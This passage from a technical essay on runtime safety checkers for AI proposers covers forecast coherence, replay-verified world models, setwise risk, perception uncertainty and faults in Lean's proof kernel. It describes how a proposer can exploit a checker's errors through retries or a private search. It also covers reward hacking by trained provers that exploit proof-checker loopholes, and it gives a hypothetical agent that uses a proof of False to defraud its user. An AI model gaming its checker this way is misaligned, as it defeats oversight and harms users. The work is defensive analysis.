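The nearest repair treats all three numbers as equally trustworthy. If 0.7 and 0.6 came from good forecasting services and 0.2 was the language model's guess, it would make more sense to keep the first two and raise the third to 0.3. The designer has to rank the sources here too.

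The checker guarantees that probabilities are coherent, but it provides no evidence that they are accurate. It would accept the values 0.95, 0.95 and 0.92 unchanged because they are coherent. If the day turns out cloudy and electricity is expensive, all three are badly wrong, with a total squared error of 2.65, compared with 0.89 for the incoherent originals.

### How coherent language models are

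In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on stock returns. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of four ranges, and in each combination of two or three of them. The researchers asked about each of these 14 events in a separate session. They then computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. To make the probabilities coherent, at least one must change by this amount or more, and none needs to change by more than this amount. For the three numbers above, it is 0.033.

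The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But squared error differed by only about 10% across the hundredfold difference in coherence, so a good coherence score is weak evidence of how much more accurate a forecaster is.

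Irrelevant details made the forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a statistically significant effect, and some other remarks increased incoherence by an order of magnitude. Averaging five answers helped only a little because 95% of the answers were identical across all five attempts. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed almost all the incoherence. A designer can prevent many rejections by asking the proposer about related events together, although Andrews and Sarkar tested this on only one model and one type of forecast.

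A failed check can also be evidence of a factual error. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven frontier models obey the law of total probability. For example, the probability of rain must equal the probability of rain given a storm front times the probability of a front, plus the probability of rain given no front times the probability of no front. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

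The checker's designers must also decide which number counts as the model's belief. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a language model has no single probability for an answer. The probability it assigns to the first word of an answer may not match the answer it would go on to write. A check on one probability does not cover a decision that uses another.

Related checks work on statements instead of probabilities. They test whether a model gives compatible answers to a question and its negation, or to two wordings of the same question. BeliefBank (2021), an early system that stored beliefs, added a memory to a language model to make its assertions consistent.

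### The cost of checking consistency

Checking three probabilities took only a few inequalities, but the work can grow quickly. A set of n yes-or-no statements can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, which is over a billion for 30 statements. Andrews and Sarkar's four ranges give 4 possible outcomes for one day and 256 for four days.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. A comment on the LessWrong post *dutch books and decision theory an introduction* gives a short proof. A bookmaker offers bets on n statements, each of which joins three simple claims with "and". Each bet costs 1 euro and pays n + 1 euros if its statement is true. All the bets together cost n euros, so someone who buys them all is certain to profit exactly when, whichever case holds, at least one statement is true. Deciding that is equivalent to 3SAT, a standard logic problem that no known method always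 solves quickly.

The proposer can take over the hard part by supplying a certificate. For the repaired probabilities, the certificate could be a list of scenarios with weights:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sunny and cheap | 0.233 |
| Sunny only | 0.433 |
| Cheap only | 0.333 |

The weights add up to 1, apart from rounding. The weights of the two sunny scenarios add up to 0.667 and those of the two cheap ones to 0.567, so the checker can confirm coherence with a few additions. If n probabilities are coherent, at most n + 1 scenarios are needed to show it, though finding them can take a long time.

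Another option is to check only small groups of related beliefs, which is fast but can miss conflicts between groups. For example, a memory might contain "the key is in the house or the car" in one group, "the key is not in the house" in a second, and "the key is not in the car" in a third. Each group is consistent, but the three statements together contradict each other.

### Programs that must reproduce the past

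A transition model is also a belief, since it predicts what each action will do. In earlier sections, engineers wrote the model, but a language model can also write one as a program, and a checker can test that program against recorded observations. Several recent systems do this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games on a 64-by-64 grid whose rules and goals the player must discover. Players can score up to 100, with higher scores for completing levels in few actions compared with humans.

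In *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), a program counts as consistent only if it reproduces the reward and selected details of the next state for every recorded transition. After any wrong prediction, the system stops the current plan and repairs the program. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.40 with this system and 1.5 without it. *PatchWorld* (2026) uses a weaker rule in other environments, accepting a new version of a program when its replay score improves. This blocks a patch that fixes a few examples but makes the program worse overall, though an accepted program may still contradict some of the record.

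In *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), an agent plays a game and can use a Python program whose four functions set up a level, apply an action, draw the resulting screen and classify the outcome as ongoing, won or lost. A verifier runs the program through the recorded actions and compares each predicted screen with the real one. The automatic planner searches for a route only if the program passes this replay for the current level. Mismatches on earlier levels produce only warnings. The agent can also ignore the program and choose its own action.

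A program may leave parts of the screen blank when it cannot determine them. A completely blank prediction would contain no mistakes and pass trivially, like the request that the charger model did not cover, so it does not count as a match.

Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using a program, all with Claude Opus 4.8, on the 25 public games. The match rates include only actions for which a working program was available beforehand.

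| Use of the program | Correct predictions before acting | Levels completed, out of 183 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 157 | 79.07 |
| The playing agent writes it | 13.9% | 162 | 85.36 |
| A second agent writes it on request | 16.2% | 166 | 88.49 |
| Automatic repair after a failed replay | 88.1% | 162 | 83.07 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but not the best play, which shows that a high match rate does not ensure good decisions. The results do not show that accuracy is harmful, because each version ran only once, five games under automatic repair reached the limit on model calls, and the 5.43-point difference between the last two versions could reverse with a different mix of games. With the version that asks a second agent on request, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each scored 100, but five of the 25 games had been used to develop the system.

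### Why replay says little about the next move

Replay tests a program only against recorded transitions. A plan to finish a new level must include at least one transition outside that record, and two programs that agree on the whole record can predict different results for that transition.

One game shows the player's remaining moves as a bar that starts full at 64 cells and drops to 63 after one move. Because the game rounds the bar's length, Lehmann and colleagues calculate that these two observations fit any budget from 43 to 127 moves. A program that sets the budget at 127 would pass the replay, but its planner might choose a 60-move route that fails at move 43. A third observation, of 61 cells, narrows the range to between 43 and 51.

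In a later level of the same game, a program had reproduced all the evidence so far and predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's cell because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but only because the contact made the patrol explode. Replay before the move had not revealed the error because no earlier transition involved such a contact. After a repair, the program matched all 168 transitions in the test and found a 12-action route that completed the level.

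A program can also predict every movement correctly but still have the wrong goal. In another game, the agents had an accurate simulator but had never seen a level end, so they guessed the goal from symbols on the screen. They planned at length for one guess after another and used 314 actions without completing a level.

Replaying recorded transitions would prove a learned program correct if the world were deterministic, the state were fully visible, and the record contained every action in every state. A game with 1,000 states and 5 actions would need 5,000 recorded transitions. Without such a record, a checker that uses the program as its transition model can guarantee that an invariant holds only in the program's model of the world.

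Lehmann and colleagues prove that a plan will work if the program correctly predicts the screens, available actions and outcomes along the plan's route, even if it is wrong elsewhere. When carrying out a validated plan, their system therefore compares each new screen with the prediction and stops before the next step if they differ. This check detects an error only after the action that reveals it. In a game, the player can then restart the level with one action, but a car may detect an error in its model only when it hits an obstacle.

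## Checkers that can err or cannot see the whole state

A checker that relies on a wrong world model will accept some actions it should reject. Checkers also err when they use a statistical test, such as a learned danger score or a few random simulations, and when their sensors show only part of the state. Engineers can at best bound how often such a checker errs, and even with a low bound on errors per proposal, a proposer that tries again after each rejection can eventually get a bad proposal accepted.

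### Retries multiply errors

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts any given bad proposal with probability α = 0.05. A bad proposal is one that could break the rule or leave the system where the fallback can no longer protect it. Suppose also that every action the proposer suggests in the present state is bad, and that it keeps suggesting new ones until one passes. If the errors on different proposals are independent, the checker rejects all of the first k with probability (1 − α)^k. The probability that at least one passes is therefore:

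1 − (1 − α)^k

This probability is 0.05 for one try, 0.40 for 10 and 0.92 for 50. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* points out that the proposer needs no bad intent, because many planners routinely retry after a rejection or generate several candidates and run one that passes.

If the errors are not independent, the probability of at least one error in k tries can be higher or lower. It is highest when no two errors ever coincide, because their probabilities then add up to kα, which is 0.5 for 10 tries and 1 for 20. It is lowest when the errors always coincide, and then it stays at 0.05 however often the proposer tries. This happens when all the errors have one source, such as a faulty sensor reading that makes every bad action look safe.

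A designer who allows at most k tries can test each proposal at the stricter level α/k, which is 0.005 for α = 0.05 and 10 tries. The chance of accepting any bad proposal then stays within 0.05, however the tries depend on each other, but the stricter test also rejects more good proposals. Limiting the number of tries fails if the test is a fixed neural network and the proposer has a copy, because the proposer can search privately for a bad action that passes and submit only that one.

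The same problem limits language models that generate many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for how often the submitted answer is correct. Suppose each answer is correct with probability 0.1, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Each attempt yields an accepted correct answer with probability 0.09 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.045. Two-thirds of accepted answers are therefore correct, and more sampling cannot raise the success rate above that. On a harder question, where only 1% of answers are correct, the limit is about 15%.

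The first acceptance takes about 7 attempts on average for the easier question and 17 for the harder one, so a long search is a reason to distrust the result. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts regraded answers that a checker had accepted, and the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the question had needed.

Adding judges helps less than it seems, because a plausible wrong answer tends to pass all of them. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, passed at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can even make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer with probability 0.9, accepts a third of the wrong answers with probability 0.8 each, and always rejects the other wrong answers. Replacing one judge with a vote among very many raises acceptance of wrong answers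 from 27% to 33%, a factor of 1.25, and acceptance of correct ones from 90% to 100%, a factor of 1.11. Voting makes accepted answers less reliable whenever acceptance of wrong answers rises by the larger factor, as it did with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

A checker can avoid the retry problem by computing the full set of actions it will accept before it checks any proposal. It then tests only whether each proposal is in that set. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* calls the set sound if it contains no bad actions. A checker has setwise risk ᾱ if the probability that its set contains at least one bad action is at most ᾱ.

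The paper's main theorem begins with the proposer most likely to get a bad proposal executed. That proposer's probability of success equals the probability that the set contains a bad action.

A proposal takes effect only if it is in the checker's set, so a bad proposal can take effect only if the set contains a bad action. Conversely, a proposer that sees the true state and the set can submit a bad action whenever the set contains one, and the system will execute it. For this proposer, the probability that a bad action takes effect equals the probability that the set contains one, so a bound that holds for every proposer requires a bound on the setwise risk.

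For the checker with α = 0.05, the set is all the actions that would pass its test. If 10 bad actions are available and the checker errs independently on each, the set contains at least one of them with probability 0.40. This is the checker's setwise risk, and it is much higher than the error rate of 0.05 on each proposal.

The theorem holds even for a proposer that sees the true state and all the sensor noise, which no real proposer does. A weaker test may be enough for a proposer that makes one suggestion per step and cannot exploit the checker's errors. But the safety argument then depends on the proposer, so engineers have to repeat it after each retraining.

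The theorem's second part covers a run of T steps:

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

Here ᾱ₁ is the setwise risk at the first step, and so on. η is the probability that the argument made at design time fails, for instance because the fallback does not protect the system as the engineers claimed. If that argument holds and no set contains a bad action, every step executes either a good proposal or a working fallback, and no violation occurs. A violation therefore requires that the argument fails or that some set contains a bad action, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. Each ᾱ must hold after any possible history, because the proposer influences which situations arise.

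A car whose checker runs every half-second makes 7,200 decisions an hour. With a setwise risk of 0.001 at each decision, the sum over an hour is 7.2, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the hourly sum at 0.01 requires a risk of about 1.4 in a million per decision.

By the theorem, a low setwise risk is necessary and sufficient for the system to rarely execute a bad proposal, whichever proposer it uses. Combined with the design-time argument and a rule that the proposer cannot bypass the checker, a low setwise risk is also sufficient for safety. It is not necessary for safety, because a bad action lacks a guarantee but may still turn out well. For example, if the car holds its speed at a gap of 49 metres, it will be 39 metres from the obstacle at the next check. Its calculated stopping distance is 40 metres, but it will still stop in time if the brakes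 are slightly stronger than the model assumes.

The theorem also shows why a proposer's stated confidence must never relax the check. If the checker skips the check whenever the proposer claims certainty, the set in effect contains every action, and no bound below 1 holds. Good calibration in the past does not help, because the proposer may lose it when retrained.

The checker can safely use information from the proposer if the set remains sound whatever the proposer sends. For example, it can apply a larger margin when the proposer reports low confidence, because this only shrinks the set.

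### Acting in every state the checker cannot rule out

So far, the braking car's checker has had the exact gap to the obstacle. Suppose its sensor now reads 52 metres with an error of at most 3 metres either way, so the true gap is between 49 and 55 metres. Holding speed at 20 metres per second still requires a gap of 50 metres, so it is safe at 52 metres but not at 49. The checker must reject the proposal because the true gap could be 49 metres.

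Proofs under the travel contract had to meet the same requirement. With C for the set of states the checker cannot rule out, the acceptable actions are:

A_common(C) = the actions that are safe in every state in C

For the car, the checker uses the shortest possible gap. If the gap is known to be exactly 52 metres, the checker allows an acceleration of up to 0.93 m/s². If the sensor reads 52 metres but could be off by up to 3 metres, the car must brake at about 0.47 m/s² or more. With a sensor accurate to 1 metre, the car could accelerate at up to 0.47 m/s². A more accurate sensor therefore lets the checker permit more actions with the same guarantee.

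Other problems have no single worst state. If a pedestrian may be on the left or right of the lane, steering right is safe in one case and steering left in the other. Braking may be the only action safe in both. If no proposal is safe in every possible state, the checker's set is empty and the fallback takes over.

Earlier readings can shrink C. Suppose the sensor read 64 ± 3 metres half a second ago, the obstacle is stationary and the car has since covered exactly 10 metres. The old reading implies a present gap between 51 and 57 metres, and the new one implies a gap between 49 and 55. The gap must therefore be between 51 and 55 metres, so holding speed is safe after all.

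*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies this idea to finite-state systems. Its shield keeps a list of the states that are still possible and updates it after each action and observation, without using probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, note that this method is sound but show that it can be too conservative to use. If a camera's neural network occasionally mistakes any position for any other, no image rules a position out. A usable checker then has to account for how likely each mistake is and accept some risk.

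### A limit on every checker

No checker can avoid both kinds of error when two states look alike but require different decisions. Take two possible states, x and x′, and an action a that is safe in x but bad in x′. The limit involves three probabilities:

- ᾱ is the setwise risk in x′, the largest probability with which the checker's set may contain a bad action there.
- β is the largest probability with which the checker may leave a out of its set in x, where a is safe.
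- δ measures how well the checker's information separates the two states. It is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any event the checker could observe. Statisticians call it the total variation distance. It is 0 if the states look identical and 1 if the checker can always tell them apart.

In state x, the checker accepts a with probability at least 1 − β. Its decision depends only on its information, so moving from x to x′ can lower this probability by at most δ. In x′ the checker therefore accepts a with probability at least 1 − β − δ. But a is bad in x′, so this probability can be at most ᾱ. Rearranging gives:

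ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose δ = 0.1, so the two states look almost alike. If the designer wants the checker to reject the useful action at most 10% of the time (β = 0.1), then ᾱ is at least 0.8. If the designer instead requires ᾱ = 0.01, the checker must reject the useful action at least 89% of the time.

The limit can also show that a cautious rule is the best possible. Suppose every sensor error between −3 and +3 metres is equally likely, and compare a true gap of 52 metres with one just under 50, where holding speed is bad. Readings range from 49 to 55 for the larger gap and from 47 to 53 for the smaller one. Two-thirds of each range overlaps with the other, so δ is one-third. A checker that uses one reading and never accepts holding speed when it is bad must therefore reject it at least two-thirds of the time when the gap is 52. The rule "accept only if the reading is at least 53" rejects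 it exactly two-thirds of the time, so no other rule based on one reading can reject it less often without sometimes accepting it when it is bad.

More readings help if their errors are independent. Five such readings raise δ to about 0.87, so an error-free checker may need to reject the safe action only 13% of the time. But if the error comes from a badly mounted sensor, all five readings share it, and δ stays at one-third.

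Some missing information cannot be recovered from any number of readings. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion paper, treats as separate questions whether readings can distinguish two particular states and whether they can establish that an action is safe. Suppose a crane may lift two crates if they weigh at most 10 tonnes together, and its scale measures only the first. Repeated weighing can distinguish two crates of 3 tonnes each from two crates of 6 tonnes each, because the first crate differs. It cannot establish that a lift is safe, because the second crate could have any weight.

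Systems with hidden states can still operate safely. If the crane's owner has established in advance that the second crate never weighs more than 4 tonnes, the checker can accept any lift in which the first weighs at most 6 tonnes, without measuring the second. The checker can also choose an action that is safe in both states, such as lifting the crates one at a time, or hand over to the fallback. The theorem rules out only a checker that reliably tells the two states apart at run time when its information is the same in both.

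### Keeping chance in the state estimate

A checker with imperfect sensors can go wrong in its estimate of the state or in its decision about which actions to accept. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* keeps separate accounts of these risks in what it calls a risk ledger:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated set C during the run. Each ε is the probability that the checker's set at that step includes an action that is unsafe in at least one state in C. The term η again covers the design-time argument.

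The paper advises designers to make the decision deterministic. If the checker computes by arithmetic which actions are safe throughout C, every ε is zero and the bound reduces to Γ + η. With Γ = 0.001 and η = 0.0001, for example, the bound for the whole run is 0.0011. If the checker instead tested actions with random simulations, and its set of safe actions was wrong with probability 0.0001 at each step, an hour of driving would add 0.72 to the bound. The deterministic version assumes that the program has no bugs.

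This arrangement also keeps retries from multiplying the risk of error. If C contains the true state, the checker judges every proposal soundly, however many there are, but if C misses it, all the judgements may be wrong together.

All the statistical work then goes into constructing C, where it is easy to overstate the guarantee. If 13 quantities each have a 95% interval and their errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain their true values only about 51% of the time. If the errors are also normally distributed, widening each interval from ±1.96 to about ±2.89 standard errors restores 95% for the whole set. The guarantee must also cover the whole run. A separate 99.9% guarantee for each of 7,200 steps gives little assurance about an hour of driving, so the paper recommends confidence sequences, which are sets designed to contain the true value at every step simultaneously, with a stated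 probability.

The probability Γ must also hold for every proposer. A hard limit on the sensor's error, such as 3 metres, meets this requirement because it applies however the car is driven. An average error rate may not meet it, because the rate can depend on how the car is driven. If a camera is accurate on 99% of ordinary journeys but fails in low sun, a new proposer could drive into low sun far more often, and the camera would then fail more often.

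The paper is a theoretical draft without experiments. Its bounds apply to a system in which every command passes through a single checker. A system with several checkers on separate channels would need a new analysis.

### Conformal guarantees tied to one proposer

Hard error limits are rarely available for a neural network that interprets camera images. Many designers therefore use conformal prediction, which turns a record of past errors into an error margin. With 99 recorded cases and a target of 95%, the designer sorts the errors by size and takes the 95th smallest. If that error is 3 metres, a margin of 3 metres covers the next case with probability at least 95%. The method needs no model of how errors arise, but the new case must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A 95% margin is also much weaker than a hard limit, since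 it could fail in about 360 of 7,200 readings.

A new proposer can break exchangeability by changing which states the system visits. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for an aircraft taxiing by camera. The perception network returns a set of possible positions and headings, and the shield allows an action only if it is allowed in all of them. The calibration data initially come from an aircraft that takes random actions without a shield, but the guarantee concerns one that follows the shield. The paper therefore leaves the intended safety guarantee unproved and suggests repeatedly collecting new data with the shield in place. In simulation, larger sets of positions led to fewer failures, but the aircraft more often got stuck with no permitted action.

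Some methods calibrate the whole system instead of its sensors. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The safety filter, itself a neural network, estimates what kind of person it is and where they are heading. It then ignores possibilities to which it assigns a low probability, so it restricts the car less than a filter that guards against every possibility. In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause accidents, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a learned filter that made no such estimates, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%.

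To certify the filter, Hu simulated 20,000 encounters and counted 438 failures. Statistically, this gives a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that this bound is too high. In 338 of the failures, the person did something the filter had excluded as unlikely. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the estimates were unreliable, and restricted the filter to the rest. In 20,000 new encounters there were 107 failures, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%.

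These rates apply to one proposer, one filter and one fixed opponent. The calculation assumes that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, which is doubtful when people react to the car. A new proposer needs new simulations, and each version uses up part of any overall error budget. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) likewise certifies a fixed combination of proposer and filters, for starting states drawn from the conditions expected in use.

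A guarantee can sometimes still hold after a small change to the proposer. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) plans a car's path around a pedestrian whose movements depend on the car's. After each change of plan, the method enlarges the safety margin in proportion to the largest change in any command. If a change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 2 metres, a change of 0.2 m/s² adds 0.4 metres to the margin. The method requires a known limit on how strongly people react, and replacing the proposer with an unrelated one could make the margin too large to use.

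### Guarantees that survive a new proposer

Scarbro and Mangal avoid part of the problem by measuring errors separately for each state. A new proposer may bring an aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often, but it doesn't change how often the camera misreads an image taken there. They use labelled images to calculate an interval for each error rate, then track every probability distribution over the aircraft's position that is consistent with these intervals and the observations so far. The shield permits an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability under every one of these distributions.

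This guarantee still holds with a new proposer as long as the true error rates stay within their intervals and the listed states capture everything that affects the errors. If "near the edge" covers both sunny and shaded stretches, a proposer that chooses the sunny ones more often changes the error rate. Fog could move the rates outside their intervals even with the old proposer. The sound version of the calculation was too slow for the largest models tested, and a faster version based on sampling does not have the proof.

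Other methods adjust the checker's caution while the system runs. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single setting λ, with higher values permitting riskier decisions. After each step, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

new λ = old λ + c × (target loss − observed loss)

The constant c sets the speed of adjustment. The system becomes more cautious when the loss is above the target and less cautious when it is below. The average loss approaches the target or falls below it for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. The proof requires that some cautious setting reliably brings the loss down within a fixed number of steps. If that setting hands control to a safe fallback, the guarantee holds however the proposer changes.

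But the guarantee covers only a long-run average. If a collision counts as a loss of 1 and the target is 0.01, a car can meet the target while colliding once every 100 steps, or every 50 seconds if each step lasts half a second. The method suits losses that the system can recover from, such as a failed grasp on a production line.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) similarly adjusts the threshold at which a learned filter takes over from the proposer. The filter scores the safety of each state. If the scores are worse than predicted, the threshold rises and the filter intervenes earlier. In simulations this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The proof holds for any proposer and bounds the long-run share of steps on which the next score falls below its predicted range.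 But the scores come from a neural network, so a dangerous state with a good score does not count as an error. The backup controller is also learned, and the paper does not certify that it is safe.

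## Bugs in the checker and the search that finds them

A proof checker applies fixed rules and makes no statistical errors, so a proposer gains nothing by repeatedly submitting false proofs if the checker's code is correct. If the code has a fault, the proposer needs to find it only once, and it can search in private because the source code of the best-known proof checkers is public.

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) described a system in which AI provers write correctness proofs for cryptographic code in real use. They wrote in May that Lean's kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". Two months later, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in that kernel, each of which let a malicious file prove any statement.

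### What a proof checker relies on

A Lean file passes through three stages. A large program called the elaborator turns the author's text and tactics into a complete proof in Lean's core logic. The kernel checks every step of that proof. A script, or a person, then decides whether the result is the theorem somebody asked for. Anyone who accepts the verdict relies on:

- the logic, whose rules must not allow a proof of a contradiction
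- the kernel's code, which must apply those rules correctly
- the compiler that translated the kernel into machine code
- the runtime, which is the supporting code that manages memory and files while a program runs
- the operating system and the processor
- the script, which must look at the right files and the right statement and allow only axioms that the users accept

The elaborator is not on the list because the kernel rechecks its output. But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file and may interfere with the kernel. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), which accompanies a set of Lean proofs about error-correcting codes, warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project can spoil the verification. The trusted computing base therefore includes the submitted file unless users recheck the finished proof somewhere those programs cannot reach.

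### Why one false proof is enough

In Lean, "False" is a statement that has no proof. If the kernel accepts a proof of it anyway, every other statement can be proved too. Suppose the kernel has accepted both A and not-A. Then "A or B" follows from A for any statement B, and because not-A rules out A, B follows.

In the travel contract, an agent with a proof of False could attach it to every request. The Airlock would still write each obligation correctly, but the kernel would accept a proof of each one. The agent could then book the hotel that pays commission, send the passport to the fraudster and claim its fee on the first day.

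A fault like this does not make existing theorems false. Proofs that don't depend on it remain valid, and after a repair, users can recheck their stored proofs with the new kernel to find any that do. People writing honest proofs are unlikely to trigger such a fault by accident. The danger comes from a proposer that searches for the fault, or that training rewards for finding it by chance.

### Two kernel faults in one week

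*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), an account by one of Lean's developers, reports that for many years people found very few faults in Lean's kernel that could let a false proof through. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such faults, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other checkers for Lean proofs and other proof assistants.

Patrick Hulin found one of these faults with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July. A malicious program inside a proof file could use the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel (Lean, 2026). Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers concluded that the fault opened no new line of attack. It did not affect people who checked untrusted proofs with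 comparator, the recommended tool.

The fault fixed six days later, in version 4.32.2, was more serious because it worked even against people who used comparator. Ramana Kumar discovered it and Kiran Gopinathan reported it. The fault was in the kernel's special code for nested definitions, in which a new data type appears inside another type. For example, a Lean user can define a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. For some nested definitions with an unused parameter, this code was incomplete and bypassed the kernel's own type checker.

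An independent checker called nanoda, written in Rust, did not have this fault, so running both programs should catch a proof that exploits only the kernel's fault. But according to the Lean (2026) note on version 4.32.2, one proof could exploit both the kernel's fault and an unrelated fault in the other checker. Kumar demonstrated this with a nanoda fault that someone else had reported and that had been fixed very recently. A slightly outdated copy of nanoda would have accepted the false proof along with the official kernel.

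The best-known false proof of that summer was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof, and blames blind spots that the two programs share. The description matches the fault fixed in 4.32.2, but the release note attributes the double failure to two unrelated faults. A second kernel would add little protection if the blind spots were shared, but if the faults were unrelated, an up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the proof.

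### A memory fault beneath a verified program

The runtime has had a fault too. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file of under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes setting a Claude agent to attack the program over a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

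The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks it. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code but two faults elsewhere. The unverified code that reads archive files could crash when a file's stated size was enormous. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. When a program tried to create an extremely large array, the size calculation overflowed, and the runtime reserved a tiny block of memory that the program then wrote past.

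The test produced a memory error but no false theorem. The error still matters for proof checking because several checkers are Lean programs that run on the same runtime.

### What a search can establish

If a kernel accepts a proof of False, it is unsound, and anyone can confirm this by running the kernel on that proof. Failed attacks, however many, can't establish that the kernel rejects every proof of False, because there are infinitely many possible files.

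*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) works out this asymmetry for programs in general. A Σ₁ statement is a claim that something, such as an exploit or a proof, exists and passes a mechanical test. A Π₁ statement is a claim that every case passes, or that none does. A single example is enough to prove a Σ₁ statement, but a Π₁ statement about infinitely many cases needs a general proof.

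They also prove that a better proposer does not remove the difference. Their result concerns a class of problems that no algorithm can decide in general, and a search that tries a limited number of candidates for each problem. Any answer the search finds is right, but for infinitely many problems that have an answer, it finds none. A better proposer finds more answers within the limit, but a failed search still doesn't prove that no answer exists. So the discoveries of 2026 improved Lean's kernel, since each led to a repair, but a later period without discoveries would be only modest evidence that no faults remain.

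### When the checker gives the rewards

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of attempt that the checker accepts more likely. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at problems that are mostly too hard for it, and the checker accepts 10 valid proofs and 20 that exploit a fault in the checker. All 30 receive the same reward, so two-thirds of the reward goes to exploiting the fault, and the next round will contain more such attempts. The exploit also carries over to new problems better than real proving skill does, because a way to prove False works on every problem, while a good idea about prime numbers works on only a few.

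*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) documents a loophole that appeared in the output of the trained prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Before version 4.20.0, the Lean command "apply?", which searches the library for a useful result, could report success although no theorem had passed the normal kernel check. Lean inserted a placeholder for the missing proof, and a second error suppressed the usual warning. At least three of the prover's claimed proofs involved this fault, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. The error in these cases was in treating the absence of a warning as a proof, not in the kernel.

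Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained in this way will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked, and he dismisses the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. Both may be right, since training can reinforce a loophole that a model first used by chance, and "apply?" is an ordinary command that an honest author might type.

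Other loopholes depend on what the scoring script permits. The command "native_decide" lets the answer of a compiled program count as a proof. This adds the whole compiler to the trusted computing base, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of False this way. A prover can also cite the desired result as an axiom if the problem file, or any file it imports, declares it as one. Millions of automated attempts may often run into a fault that a human author would meet once in a lifetime. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that training use the strictest verification available.

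### Defences and what gets past them

An axiom audit, like the one Koomullil applied to certificates, can reveal a missing proof, a planted axiom, or the use of "native_decide". It cannot reveal a kernel fault, because a proof that exploits one needs no axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Those are a version of the axiom of choice, a rule that statements which imply each other are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal. If the audit runs in the same process as the submitted file, malicious code in the file may be able to change the result.

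Rechecking a proof in a separate process protects the kernel from malicious programs. Lean exports the finished proof to a file that contains only data, and a fresh program checks that file, so no code from the submission runs alongside the kernel. This stops attacks that use the fault fixed in 4.32.1, but not those that use the fault fixed in 4.32.2, which the proof data itself could trigger.

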